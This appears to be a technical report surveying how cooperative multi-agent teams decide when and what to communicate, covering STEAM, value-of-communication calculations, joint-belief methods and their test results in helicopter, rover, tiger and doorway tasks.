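An agent may also be unsure whether what it has seen really ends the joint activity. If the probability that it does is δ, and a false alarm causes a nuisance cost *n*, the condition becomes

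δ · τ · *L* > *c* + (1 − δ) · *n*.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a tank makes the planned route unusable, no teammate has seen the tank, *L* is 10 and a message costs 1. The left side is then 3. If a false alarm costs 2, the right side is 2.4 and the pilot should call off the route, but if a false alarm costs 4, the right side is 3.8 and it shouldn't. The pilot can instead warn of a possible threat, which causes no nuisance but brings less benefit.

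STEAM uses only low, medium or high as values for these quantities. To estimate τ, an agent assumes that teammates in the same place see what it sees. The designer has to supply the costs.

Tambe compared a team that used STEAM with one that always sent messages and one that sent them only when a mistake would do serious harm. Teams of four simulated pilots flew an attack mission under six sets of conditions. The STEAM team completed every mission, sending fewer messages when their cost rose from low to medium and more when visibility was poor. The team that always communicated also completed every mission, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and its simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six pilots.

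The nearly silent team got stuck on its way to the battle position under normal conditions. On a different mission, escorting transport helicopters, it succeeded with only one or two messages, fewer than the STEAM team used. But when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the STEAM team still performed properly and the nearly silent team didn't. These tests show that selective communication can preserve a team's performance with far fewer messages. Tambe didn't put missions and messages on a common scale of reward, so the tests can't show how close STEAM comes to the best possible policy.

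### An escort, a transport and a radar

Pynadath and Tambe made that comparison with their COM-MTDP model. Two helicopters fly in a straight line from position 0 to a destination at position 10. An enemy radar is at one of positions 1 to 8, each equally likely, and neither pilot knows which. The escort flies one position per step and can destroy the radar on reaching it. The transport must fly close to the ground to avoid detection, which limits it to half a position per step. Once the radar is gone, it can safely fly at normal height and double its speed. The team earns a fixed reward for each step that each helicopter spends at the destination, so it gains from arriving early.

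After destroying the radar, the escort can send an all-clear message. The transport may also see the destruction for itself, in which case the message adds nothing. If *d* is the transport's distance from the radar, the probability of seeing it is

λ · e^(−*d*(1 − λ)).

The parameter λ measures how observable the radar's destruction is to the transport, from 0 (never seen) to 1 (always seen). If λ is 0.7 and the transport is two positions away, it has a 38% chance of seeing the destruction.

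Pynadath and Tambe varied both observability and message cost from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 121 versions of the task. For each, they calculated the expected reward for an escort that stays silent, one that follows the Jennings rule and so always sends the all-clear, and one that uses STEAM with a low or medium cost of miscoordination. They left out STEAM's high-cost setting because the other two did better.

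The table shows how much less each rule earned than a locally optimal policy. When the escort learns that the radar is gone, this policy compares the expected reward from sending the all-clear then with that from never sending it. The calculation covers every past consistent with what the escort knows and every possible future.

| Rule | Mean loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.160 | 0.700 |
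| Jennings | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

The Jennings rule does worst when observability and the message cost are both 1. The transport then always sees the destruction itself, so the escort's message incurs the full cost without adding any information. Silence does worst when both are 0, because a message would be free and the transport has no other way to learn of the destruction.

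The mean losses depend on which versions of the task the researchers included. Silence and the Jennings rule nearly tie over message costs from 0 to 1, but if the costs had run from 0 to 2, the Jennings rule would have had a much larger mean loss and silence a smaller one. A single small simulation can disprove a general claim, such as that teammates should always reach mutual belief about a finished goal, but it can't show how often real teams face the conditions in which that claim fails. This simulation has two agents, one possible message and an exact model of the task, which few designers would have. Pynadath and Tambe expect the rules to rank in the same order, with larger losses, in a task with several decisions about whether to send a message, but they didn't test this.

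### Why STEAM sends too much

The value of the all-clear depends on how far the transport still has to fly. If the radar was at position 1, the transport is also at position 1 when the message arrives, and it reaches the destination in 9 steps instead of 18. If the radar was at position 8, the transport has reached position 4.5 and needs 6 steps instead of 11. The message saves an average of seven steps over the eight radar positions. Silence loses 0.700 when the transport can't see the destruction and messages are free, so each step saved must be worth 0.1.

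| Radar position | Steps saved by the message | Value if the transport sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 or 3 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 4 or 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 6 or 7 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.5 |

The locally optimal escort sends the message only when its value exceeds its cost. As the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the escort gradually sends fewer messages, stopping first when the transport is closest to the destination. A STEAM escort can't do this because τ and *L* are fixed for each version of the task, so it either always sends the all-clear or never does, wherever the transport is.

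This lack of flexibility explains only part of STEAM's loss. Suppose the transport sees nothing and a message costs 0.7. Always sending and never sending then earn the same, while sending only when the radar was at one of the first three positions earns 0.05 more. At any other price, the better of the two fixed choices falls less than 0.05 short of the locally optimal policy.

The larger losses arise because STEAM switches between sending and not sending under the wrong conditions. With a medium cost of miscoordination and low observability, the escort sends the message however high the price. If the transport sees nothing and the price is 1, the message gains only 0.7 on average, so the team loses 0.3. STEAM can also send too little. At an observability of 0.7, the escort sends nothing under either setting, even when messages are cheap.

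Tambe had already noticed excess communication in a more realistic helicopter simulation, but treated it as an isolated case. Pynadath and Tambe recreated the conditions in their small model and found the same behaviour whenever observability was low and message costs were high, which helped to explain the earlier result.

### Waiting to see whether a message is needed

Under the locally optimal policy, the escort decides whether to send the all-clear only at the moment it learns that the radar is gone. Pynadath and Tambe also searched all possible policies for the globally optimal one. Under that policy, when observability is high, the escort waits one step after destroying the radar and watches the transport. If the transport has moved a full position, it must have seen the destruction, so the escort stays silent. If it has moved only half a position, it is still flying low, so the escort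 sends the all-clear.

To see why this helps, suppose there is an 80% chance that the transport saw the destruction, a message costs 0.2, and the all-clear is worth 0.7 if the transport didn't see it. Sending at once costs 0.2. Never sending loses 0.7 one time in five, or 0.14 on average. If the escort waits, it has to send only one time in five, and in those cases the transport arrives at most one step later, which loses another 0.1. The average cost of waiting is at most 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.06.

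The method works because the escort can always see the transport's position, so it can infer what the transport knows from its movement, without a message. Pynadath and Tambe hadn't programmed this inference into the model but found it through their general search.

Across the 121 versions, the globally optimal policy earned 0.011 more on average than the locally optimal one, and at most 0.120 more. Finding the globally optimal policy always took more than 150 minutes, compared with less than 5 seconds for the locally optimal one. But the time needed to find the locally optimal policy also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so STEAM's single comparison may still be the only practical choice in a large task.

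## Calculating the value of a message

An agent with a good model of its task can calculate the value of a particular message, which the rules in the previous section don't require. It estimates how much more the team would earn if it sent the message now than if it stayed silent, and sends the message if that gain is greater than the cost. STEAM makes a coarse version of this comparison, using low, medium and high instead of calculated values.

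### What information is worth to one decision maker

In 1966, Ronald Howard defined the value of a piece of information as how much obtaining it is expected to increase the value of the best plan. His example was a construction company deciding how much to pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before submitting its own sealed bid.

Suppose robot B has to fetch a lighter load, which it can lift alone. The reward is 10, and there is again a 90% chance that the load is at the usual site. B earns 9 on average if it has to guess and 10 if it knows the location, so the information is worth 1. All of that value comes from the one morning in ten when the information changes where B goes.

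For a decision maker who cares only about the average payoff, the value is this simple difference. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two measures for people who also care about risk: the increase in expected utility and the most a person should pay for the information. The teams in this report maximise expected reward, so the difference is enough.

The value of information is much harder to calculate when a decision maker can gather several pieces of it, one after another. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, discuss this problem for programs that help doctors choose medical tests. The value of a test depends on which tests might follow it, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Designers therefore used a myopic calculation, which values each test as if the doctor will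 act immediately after seeing its result. If the best test is worth more than it costs, the program recommends it and then repeats the calculation. Heckerman and colleagues point out that this procedure is "inconsistent with its own assumptions", because it allows further tests after assuming there won't be any.

The myopic calculation can stop too early. Suppose B has two detectors, each of which independently identifies the right site 80% of the time. If one detector points to the unusual site, the probability that the load is there rises from 10% to 31%. B should still go to the usual site, so a single reading is worth nothing. If both detectors point to the unusual site, the probability rises to 64% and B should go there. The two readings together are worth 0.28, so they are worth taking if each costs 0.1, but a myopic robot takes neither.

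To correct this, Heckerman and colleagues rank the tests when no single test is worth its cost, then value the top two together, the top three, and so on. The error may often be small for a single decision maker. They cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which a myopic calculation didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

### From one agent to a team

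*Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* (Becker, Carlin and colleagues, 2009) applies the idea to messages, developing a 2005 paper by Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein. Its agents have independent local states, like the robots on the grid, and communicate by sync at a cost of *c* per exchange.

Before the task begins, a planner finds the best joint policy for a team that never communicates. The agents follow this policy until one of them starts an exchange. They then switch to the best no-communication policy for the state they have just shared.

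At each step, agent *i* knows its own state *s*ᵢ, the last shared state and how long ago the exchange took place. It calculates the value of communication as

VoC = Σ P(*s*ⱼ) · [*V*\*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) − *c* − *V*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)],

where the sum runs over every state *s*ⱼ that the other agent might be in.

- P(*s*ⱼ) is the probability that the other agent is in that state, given the last shared state, the time since then and the policy it has been following.
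- *V*\* is the team's expected reward if the agents synchronise now and switch to a new policy.
- *V* is the team's expected reward if they carry on with their current policies.

The agent starts an exchange if the total is positive. In the original two-site task, when A sees the load at the unusual site, its message is worth 10 − *c*. If B could ask for the location, its question would be worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 − *c*, or 1 − *c*.

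This calculation is myopic because *V*\* and *V* both assume that nobody will communicate after the current step. It also assumes that only agent *i* might start an exchange now. Without these assumptions, the value of an exchange would depend on every later exchange, and those would depend on what each agent sees before then. Finding the best policy for such a team is NP-complete. The two assumptions make the calculation simpler because the agent needs only the values of policies without communication, which existing planning algorithms can compute.

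The time needed for the myopic calculation is polynomial in the number of local states but exponential in the number of agents. On a five-by-five grid, a robot with one teammate has to consider 25 possible positions, while a robot with nine teammates has to consider 25^9, or nearly 4 trillion, combinations. Storing earlier results reduces the work. The agent can also stop adding up the expected gain once the running total exceeds *c*, because *V*\* is never lower than *V*, so the remaining terms can't reduce the total.

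### Two rovers that call too often

A small example from Becker and colleagues shows how the basic myopic rule can fail. Rover 1 collects a sample that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and then rover 2 collects one. The team earns 2 regardless, plus 10 if the samples match. Rover 2 plans to go to site 2, which is right if rover 1 found type A, but it should go to site 3 if rover 1 found type B. Without communication, the team earns 12 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 7.

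Either rover can call the other once rover 1 has its sample. If rover 1 has found type B, it knows a call will raise the team's reward from 2 to 12, so the call is worth 10 − *c*. If it has found type A, a call is worth −*c*. Rover 2 doesn't know which type rover 1 has found, so it averages the two cases and values a call at 5 − *c*.

When a call costs less than 5, rover 2 therefore always calls, and the team earns 12 − *c*. Half of these calls are unnecessary. If rover 2 left the decision to rover 1, the team would avoid them and earn 12 − *c*/2.

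| Price per exchange | Basic rule | Only rover 1 calls, if it finds type B | No calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11.5 | 7 |
| 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.75 | 7 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

Under the basic rule, rover 2 stops calling once the cost of an exchange reaches 5, and the team's net reward jumps. The team earns 7.5 when an exchange costs 4.5, the same as when it costs 9. This could not happen under the best policy, because when the cost falls, a team can keep the same policy and do at least as well. If a team's expected net reward rises with the cost, its communication rule must be suboptimal.

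### What silence reveals

Rover 2 misjudges what will happen if it doesn't call. The formula assumes that rover 1 won't call either, so rover 2 expects to go to the wrong site half the time. But rover 1 calls whenever it finds type B, so rover 2 would find out anyway, and its own call only adds to the cost.

Becker and colleagues explain the error with a story about two people cooking a meal. Alice drives to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts on the rest of the food. If the shop has run out of something, they will have to cook a different meal. Phone calls between them are cheap but not free. Under the basic rule, Bob should keep phoning to ask whether the car has broken down, whether there is traffic and whether the shop has what they need. In real life he doesn't, because he knows Alice would have called if she had run into a problem.

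To see how much Bob can learn from Alice's silence, suppose that each minute she has a 5% chance of running into her first problem. If Bob ignores her silence, then after 20 minutes he thinks there is a 64% chance that she has had a problem, and calling her seems more and more worthwhile. If he is certain that she would have called him about a problem, the probability stays at zero however long she has been away.

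Bob also needs to consider how reliable Alice's phone is. If there is a 2% chance that it has been dead since she left, then after 20 minutes of silence there is a 3% chance of an unreported problem. That might justify a call if a ruined meal would be bad enough, but the call wouldn't get through if her phone is dead.

### Counting each exchange once

To correct the first error, Becker and colleagues have the planner choose both agents' communication policies together. It draws up a table with a row for each state that agent 1 might be in and a column for each state that agent 2 might be in. The entry for a pair of states is the probability of that pair multiplied by the net gain from synchronising there:

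*M*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = P(*s*₁) · P(*s*₂) · [*V*\*(*s*₁, *s*₂) − *c* − *V*(*s*₁, *s*₂)].

Under the basic rule, agent 1 starts an exchange if the entries in its row have a positive sum, and agent 2 starts one if the entries in its column do. For the two rovers with a message cost of 4.5, the table has one column because rover 2 has only one possible state.

| Rover 1's sample | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type A | 0.5 × (0 − 4.5) = −2.25 |
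| Type B | 0.5 × (10 − 4.5) = 2.75 |

The type B row is positive and so is the column, which adds up to 0.5. Both rovers therefore decide to call, and each counts the 2.75 as a gain from its own call, although the team receives it only once. The team gains 0.5 over silence when both call, compared with 2.75 if only rover 1 calls.

Double counting can even make a team worse off than if it never communicated. In another of Becker and colleagues' examples, one agent's row adds up to 2 and the other agent's column adds up to 1, so both decide to communicate. Yet the row and column together add up to −1 when the entry they share is counted only once, so that entry must be 4. If only the first agent communicates, the team gains 2.

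The planner should therefore have agents communicate in the set of rows and columns whose entries, each counted once, have the highest total. Checking every set takes time exponential in the size of the table. Becker and colleagues suggest a faster search that changes the agents' choices as long as the total improves. It ends at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither agent can improve by changing only its own.

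Such a pair isn't always the best one. For the two rovers at a communication cost of 4.5, suppose rover 2 always calls and rover 1 never does. Rover 1 can't improve on this alone, because every case already leads to an exchange. If only rover 2 changed its policy and stopped calling, the team would lose 0.5. The search could therefore stop there, even though the team would gain another 2.25 if the rovers swapped roles. Running the search from several starting points would make this less likely.

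### Waiting for a better moment

The basic rule also doesn't account for later chances to communicate. An agent following it sends a message as soon as the message is worth more than it costs, even if the team would do better to wait. The escort helicopter in the previous section gained by waiting a step to see whether its message was still needed. Waiting can also let the agents communicate once instead of twice, if the other agent is about to learn something worth sharing.

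Becker and colleagues first correct this by having the agent calculate what a message would be worth one step later:

VoC(delay) = Σ P(*s*ᵢ′) · max(0, VoC at the next step in state *s*ᵢ′).

The sum runs over the states that the agent might be in after its next action. The maximum with zero is included because the agent can still stay silent then. The agent sends now only if the message's value is positive and higher than the value of waiting. If the other agent needs the information immediately, the message will have a lower value at the next step, so the comparison accounts for the loss from delay. An agent that waits doesn't commit to sending at the next step, because it repeats the comparison then.

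In a second rover example, the two rovers learn useful facts one after the other and have a chance to communicate after each. At communication costs between 0.5 and 1, rovers using the basic rule average one exchange per run, half from each chance. With the delay correction, they wait for the second chance and average half an exchange per run, with no loss of task reward.

The delay correction does not prevent double counting. At prices between 1 and 1.5, both rovers may start an exchange at the second chance, and they communicate 75% of the time under either the basic rule or the delay rule. With the joint table, one rover always stays silent and they communicate 50% of the time. Neither correction is better at every price.

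Becker and colleagues combine the two in a method called Model-Lookahead. The planner chooses a horizon of *h* steps and assumes that the agents will communicate as well as possible within it and never afterwards. It replaces *V* and *V*\* in the joint table with values that account for the exchanges still to come within the horizon. To find those values, it fills in a similar table for each later step. With a horizon of zero, the method is the same as using the original joint table.

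### Tests with rovers and satellites

Becker and colleagues tested the combined method on a larger rover problem with six time steps. One rover could visit five sites in a partly fixed order, while the other moved in a straight line through its own sites. The rovers didn't know in advance which of five classes of data each site held. Each rover had eight units of battery. Moving to another site used one unit, a quick analysis to identify the class used one, and a detailed analysis to collect the data used two. The rovers earned 10 for jointly collecting data of any of the first four classes, and 1 for data of the fifth.

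With a horizon of two steps, Model-Lookahead earned significantly more reward than the basic rule. Its expected reward fell smoothly as the cost of a message rose from 0 to 5, without the jumps that would indicate a faulty rule. Calculating the whole policy took about 11 seconds with the basic rule and about 50% longer with the joint table alone. The time rose exponentially over the first few steps of lookahead, then levelled off as the horizon approached the length of the task, because the planner could reuse more earlier results.

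The second test involved two satellites that scan the ground in different bands. The length of each scan was uncertain. The task had eight time steps and four locations, which gave each satellite 289 possible states. Because the problem was this large, the researchers used a faster algorithm to plan the satellites' actions. Scanning the four locations earned 0.5, 5, 5 and 10, with an extra 20 if both satellites scanned the second location at the fifth time step.

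The first satellite always finished its first scan in one step, while the second took about four. The first then had to choose between continuing its own scans and waiting for the joint one. A call would help only if the second satellite finished early enough, and the second satellite had that information. Under the basic rule, the first satellite called too often after its first scan because it didn't account for the chance that the second would call later. Model-Lookahead with a one-step horizon did better at every message cost except zero, where constant calls carried no penalty, and costs so high that no call was worthwhile.

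These results support the diagnosis of the two errors, since correcting them helped in two tasks with two action planners. They don't show how much reward the method still misses, because neither test compared it with the best possible policy. Both tests also involved only two agents with exact models of their tasks.

### Actions planned for a silent team

Even if the horizon covers the whole task, Model-Lookahead may not find the best joint policy. It improves the timing of communication, but it still takes the agents' actions from a plan for a team that will never communicate again. Under such a plan, the agents avoid places that are valuable only if they can coordinate when they get there.

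Suppose two rovers can go to a safe site and earn 8, or to a ridge with two rock formations, one of which is valuable. At the ridge, they earn 12 if they both examine the valuable formation and nothing otherwise. Each formation is equally likely to be the valuable one, and only rover 1 can tell which it is once they arrive. Without communication, the ridge is worth 6 on average, so a planner that ignores communication sends the rovers to the safe site. If rover 1 could make a call that costs 1 whenever the valuable formation isn't the one they had planned to examine, the ridge would be worth 11.5, which is 3.5 more than the safe site. A better rule for when to call can't recover this difference, because the rovers never go to the ridge.

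Sudhakara and colleagues' coordinator method, which is for the same kind of team, avoids this problem by planning messages and actions together. It also updates the coordinator's belief after every silence. The probabilities in Becker and colleagues' table, as written, don't rule out states in which an agent would already have called. But the number of possible rules limits the coordinator method to much smaller problems. Each satellite has an average of about 36 possible states per time step, so it would have 2^36, or about 69 billion, possible sending rules.

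### Agents that interact and models that are incomplete

Becker and colleagues also assume that an agent's actions don't affect what the others see or where they end up. If they did, agents would learn about each other without messages. For example, if a robot tries to move forward and fails, its wheels may be slipping or another robot may be in the way, so the failure changes its belief about where the other robot is. The calculation of P(*s*ⱼ) would have to include such clues. Their method also depends on every message having the same cost, which rules out partial reports that cost less.

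Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) extended the value of communication to Dec-POMDPs, in which an agent may not fully observe even its own situation. Each agent must therefore reason about the other agents' beliefs as well as their states, both before and after a message. They found the same tendency to communicate too much, again because agents overlook that they could send a message later or that another agent could send one.

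All these calculations also require the probability of each event and the value of every outcome. A sender can reduce these requirements by modeling only how its teammates will choose. In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), a sender assumes that its teammates usually pick the option that looks best given what the team has shared. It predicts their choices with and without the message, then uses its own, better-informed belief to estimate how good those choices would be. The value of the message is the difference between the two estimates. In a rescue task, a robot's announcement that it is going to a particular survivor has a high value if a teammate would otherwise have gone to the same one. This calculation doesn't require a plan for the rest of the task, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the sender's model of its teammates.

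Another way is to estimate the values from experience. Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication*, consider a sender at a road junction that may have seen a pedestrian, a hidden cyclist and signs of congestion, and must decide which of these facts to send to each receiver. They sent the receivers random selections of facts and recorded how much each receiver's next action contributed to the team's reward. They then trained a model to predict this contribution from what the sender knows and which facts it sends. The value of a fact is the predicted contribution if the sender sends every fact, minus the prediction if it leaves that one out.

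Some of these values are negative. Dehghani and colleagues' receivers follow fixed policies that may respond badly to a stale or misleading fact. In Howard's theory, by contrast, a decision maker can always ignore information, so having it never makes the best plan worse.

In tests with four receivers, the estimates correctly predicted whether a fact would help or harm in 68.4% of the cases where it had a noticeable effect. Their ranking of the facts agreed only weakly with the reference values (rank correlation 0.302). Even so, when the sender could send only some of the facts, using the estimates to choose them separately for each receiver consistently did better than choosing at random or sending everyone the same selection. The estimates cover only a single round of messages and ignore what the sender might say in the next one.

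## Sending only what would change the team's action

The methods in the previous section start from a plan for a team that never communicates. Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005), in *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, instead start from a plan for a team whose members share every observation. Before the task, a planner solves the easier problem of finding the best joint policy for such a team, assuming that messages carry no penalty. During the task, messages do carry a penalty, so the agents decide which ones are worth sending.

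The joint policy assigns a joint action to each joint belief. Agents that haven't shared their observations can't calculate the joint belief, so each agent keeps a list of every joint belief the team might hold and how likely each one is. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, sets out what an agent does at each step:

1. It finds the joint action with the highest expected value over the whole list, ignoring any observations it hasn't sent.
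2. It makes a copy of the list, removes everything that conflicts with its own observations, and finds the best joint action for this shorter list.
3. If the new action beats the old one by more than the message price, with both valued on the shorter list, it broadcasts all its unsent observations. Every agent then shortens its own list to match.
4. Once nobody has anything more to send, it carries out its part of the joint action and extends the list to cover everything the team might observe next.

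All the agents have the same list because it depends only on what everyone knows, so they always choose the same joint action. But an agent can't act on an observation it hasn't sent, however strong the evidence.

### Two agents and a tiger

Roth demonstrates the method on a standard test problem. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step, each agent can open either door or listen.

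| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| Both listen | −2 |

An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 70% of the time, independently of the other agent. Once a door opens, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. Opening a door together would earn 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15 on average, so both agents listen. The list then has four entries.

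| First agent hears | Second agent hears | Probability | Chance that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 29% | 84.5% |
| Left | Right | 21% | 50% |
| Right | Left | 21% | 50% |
| Right | Right | 29% | 15.5% |

Averaged over this list and including future rewards, listening again is worth 29.2 and opening either door together is worth 10.1. If the first agent heard the tiger on the left, it can rule out the bottom two rows. Listening is still the best action for the remaining rows, so the agent sends nothing.

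Both agents listen again, and the list grows to 16 entries. If the first agent hears the tiger on the left a second time, opening the right door together is worth 34.22 on its shortened list, compared with 32.76 for listening. A message is therefore worth 1.46, and the agent sends one if it costs less than that.

If the second agent has heard the tiger once on each side, it has nothing useful to add, and they both open the door on the right. If it has heard the tiger on the right twice, it replies with those observations. The two reports cancel out, and the agents go back to listening.

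Without messages, the agents never open a door, because their shared list stays balanced between left and right. They lose 2 at every step, or 9.37 over six steps with a discount factor of 0.9. The other results in the table below are averages from 20,000 six-step trials, before any charge for messages.

| Communication rule | Task reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
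| Send if it changes the joint action | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| Send at random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |
| Never send | −9.37 | 0 | 0 |

The selective rule achieves 89% of the gain from sharing everything with 18% of the messages. It also earns a higher net reward once each message costs more than about 0.22. It misses the rest of the gain because it is slower to act. If both agents hear the tiger on the left at the first step, a team that shares everything can open the right-hand door immediately. Under the selective rule, neither agent has enough evidence to send a message, so both must listen again.

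Roth also tested two agents that transmit data over a shared channel and lose it if they transmit at the same time. The agents earned 5.23 with 18 messages when they shared everything, and the same with 7.6 messages when they used the selective rule. They earned 5.26 with 7.7 messages when they sent at random, so this test shows that the team needed fewer messages, but not that the rule helped choose which ones to send.

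### Why the rule sends too little

The value of 1.46 is too low because the calculation assumes that all messages will be free from the next step onwards. Roth's agents therefore tend to wait too long. If a message costs 2, an agent that has heard the tiger twice on the left stays silent because it expects the team to pool everything for free one step later. But in the trials, each message the team sent was worth an average of 8.3 compared with never sending any. By contrast, Becker and colleagues' basic rule assumes that nobody will communicate again, and its agents communicate too often.

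The agents also learn nothing from silence. If both agents have listened twice and neither has sent a message, each must have heard the tiger once on each side, since hearing it twice on the same side would have led to a message. Only four of the 16 entries fit this, but the agents keep all 16. Roth leaves the interpretation of silence to future work.

Agents also mostly report surprises, because they have no reason to send observations that support the team's current belief. The team may therefore hear about one unusual observation and none of the ordinary ones that outweigh it. Roth notes that this can bias the team's belief, and that in some problems the rule may not easily beat sending at random.

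### How quickly the list grows

In the tiger problem, each silent step multiplies the number of possible histories by four. There are 1,024 after five steps and more than a million after ten. With three agents, there are more than a billion after ten.

Roth limits the list by keeping a random sample of fixed size. The agents synchronise their random number generators so that they all draw the same sample. With a sample of 500 histories, the team did significantly worse than with the full list. With 5,000, it did almost as well. A small sample can by chance contain too many histories in which both agents heard the same thing. The agents then sometimes open a door after listening only once, and find the tiger more often.

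But in a six-step task, the full list has at most 1,024 entries when the agents choose their last action, so a sample of 5,000 saves nothing. Sampling helps only when agents are silent for longer.

Merging equivalent histories can save more. The order of the observations doesn't matter in the tiger problem, so after ten steps of listening it would be enough to track how many times each agent had heard the tiger on the left. That leaves 11 × 11 = 121 cases instead of a million. Roth keeps full histories because agents need to work out which ones are consistent with each message they receive, and few problems can be summarized this simply.

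### Choosing which observations to send

An agent that sends its whole history may include observations that don't help. In the tiger problem, anything it heard before a door last opened is out of date, and hearing the tiger once on each side gives the team no information about where the tiger is. *What to Communicate?* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2006) addresses how to choose which observations to send, which matters when the communication penalty applies to each observation instead of being fixed per message.

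Roth's method first finds the action the team would choose if the agent sent its whole history. If that action isn't sufficiently better than the current one, the agent sends nothing. Otherwise it builds a message one observation at a time, always adding the one that most favours the new action over the current one. It stops when the message is enough to change the team's choice or reaches a size limit.

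To test this, Roth placed two agents on a 5 by 5 grid that represented either Colorado or Wyoming. The agents had to meet in Denver if they were in Colorado and in Cheyenne if they were in Wyoming. They saw mountains 50% of the time in Colorado and 30% in Wyoming. Signs for Pikes Peak were rarer but much stronger evidence for Colorado, and signs for Old Faithful were evidence for Wyoming.

Suppose an agent has seen two mountains, a sign for Old Faithful and a sign for Pikes Peak, and can send only two of these four observations. If it chose the two most informative ones, it would send both signs, which cancel each other out. The step-by-step method instead selects the Pikes Peak sign and then a mountain, which together favour going north to Denver.

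This message makes the case for Colorado look stronger than it is. If the signs are equally informative in each direction, the agent's four observations give a 74% chance of Colorado, but the two it sends give 83%. The teammate can't know that the agent left out the sign for Old Faithful.

| What the agent sends | Task reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole unsent history | −3.80 | 3.75 | 12.0 |
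| Selected observations | −4.01 | 4.50 | 6.44 |

The difference in reward isn't statistically significant. Selecting which observations to send nearly halves the number sent but increases the number of messages. If a message contains just enough evidence to change the team's action, a teammate can easily overturn that change, and the first agent may then have to send the observations it held back. By these averages, selection reduces the total cost only if each observation costs more than about 13% of the fixed cost of a message.

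The choice of observations matters most when agents can send very few. With a limit of one observation every five steps, the method scored −5.59, while choosing at random scored −9.25. With a limit of five, the method scored −4.90 and choosing at random scored −5.35.

### Asking a teammate only near the doorway

There are often only a few places where an agent needs to know what a teammate is doing. *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs* (Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, 2012) describes two robots that start on opposite sides of a narrow doorway and have to swap sides without colliding. Each robot knows its own position and can ask for the other's, but it incurs a penalty for asking.

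A robot plans its questions by assuming that its teammate will act as if both robots could see everything. This makes the teammate a predictable part of the environment, so the robot can plan as a single agent, with asking as one of its possible actions. When there is no penalty for asking, the robot asks all along its route. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, it asks only near the doorway. It asks about 1.3 questions per run if its moves sometimes fail, and 0.1 if they always succeed.

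Melo and colleagues then tested the method on eight maps. Asking a question reduced the reward by 0.1, and questions failed at least 20% of the time. The table gives the total discounted reward, including these deductions, on three of the maps.

| Map | Sees everything for free | Planned questions | Never ask | Ask at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small map 1 | 5.79 | 5.13 | −1.83 | 1.96 |
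| Small map 2 | 5.25 | 3.60 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Large map | 5.31 | 5.26 | 5.31 | 3.29 |

On the large map, the robots rarely get in each other's way, and planned questions earn about the same as never asking. Asking at every step loses about 2, which is what a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to over a 250-step run. The robots therefore seem to have kept asking, and incurring the penalty, after they reached their goals, which makes this fixed schedule look worse than necessary. Even with those 2 points added back, it would have earned only 3.96 on the first small map, less than the planned questions did.

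The method depends on robots rarely affecting each other. If they interact often, a teammate with limited information won't behave much like one that sees everything. Goldman and Zilberstein (2008) also used long periods of independence. After each synchronisation, their agents receive individual plans and follow them separately, so the main decision is how long to wait before synchronising again.

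### Acting on what teammates haven't heard

Roth's agents ignore private evidence unless they share it. A planner that Wu, Zilberstein and Chen published in 2011 lets agents act on observations they haven't shared. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2016) explain in *Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication* that the planner's agents all compute the same policy, which specifies what each agent should do for each history it might have had, so teammates have already allowed for each agent's response to its own observations. To limit computation, the agents keep a small pool of possible histories. An agent sends a message when its latest observation is very unlikely under every history in the pool, regardless of the penalty for sending one.

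Gasparini and colleagues account for the cost of communicating but give up guaranteed coordination. Each agent keeps only histories that fit its own observations, predicts what its teammates will do, and chooses its best response. Agents can end up keeping different histories, so they sometimes miscoordinate. An agent starts a synchronisation if it expects the gain from pooling everyone's observations to exceed the cost.

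The table compares the two planners over 100 steps. It shows net reward, with the average number of exchanges in brackets.

| Task | Price per exchange | Communicate if surprised | Communicate if worth the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0 | −62.9 (24.5) | 207.3 (36.3) |
| Tiger | 5 | −185.3 (24.5) | −6.7 (7.6) |
| Mars rovers | 0 | 150.9 (15.5) | 284.6 (30.9) |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 119.7 (15.5) | 222.6 (15.9) |

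The planner that accounts for message costs does better in every row, but it cuts communication too much in the tiger problem. If its agents had behaved as they did when exchanges were free, their reward after subtracting 5 for each of the 36.3 exchanges would have been 25.8 instead of −6.7. With three agents, the same calculation gives 272.6, compared with the 200.3 they earned.

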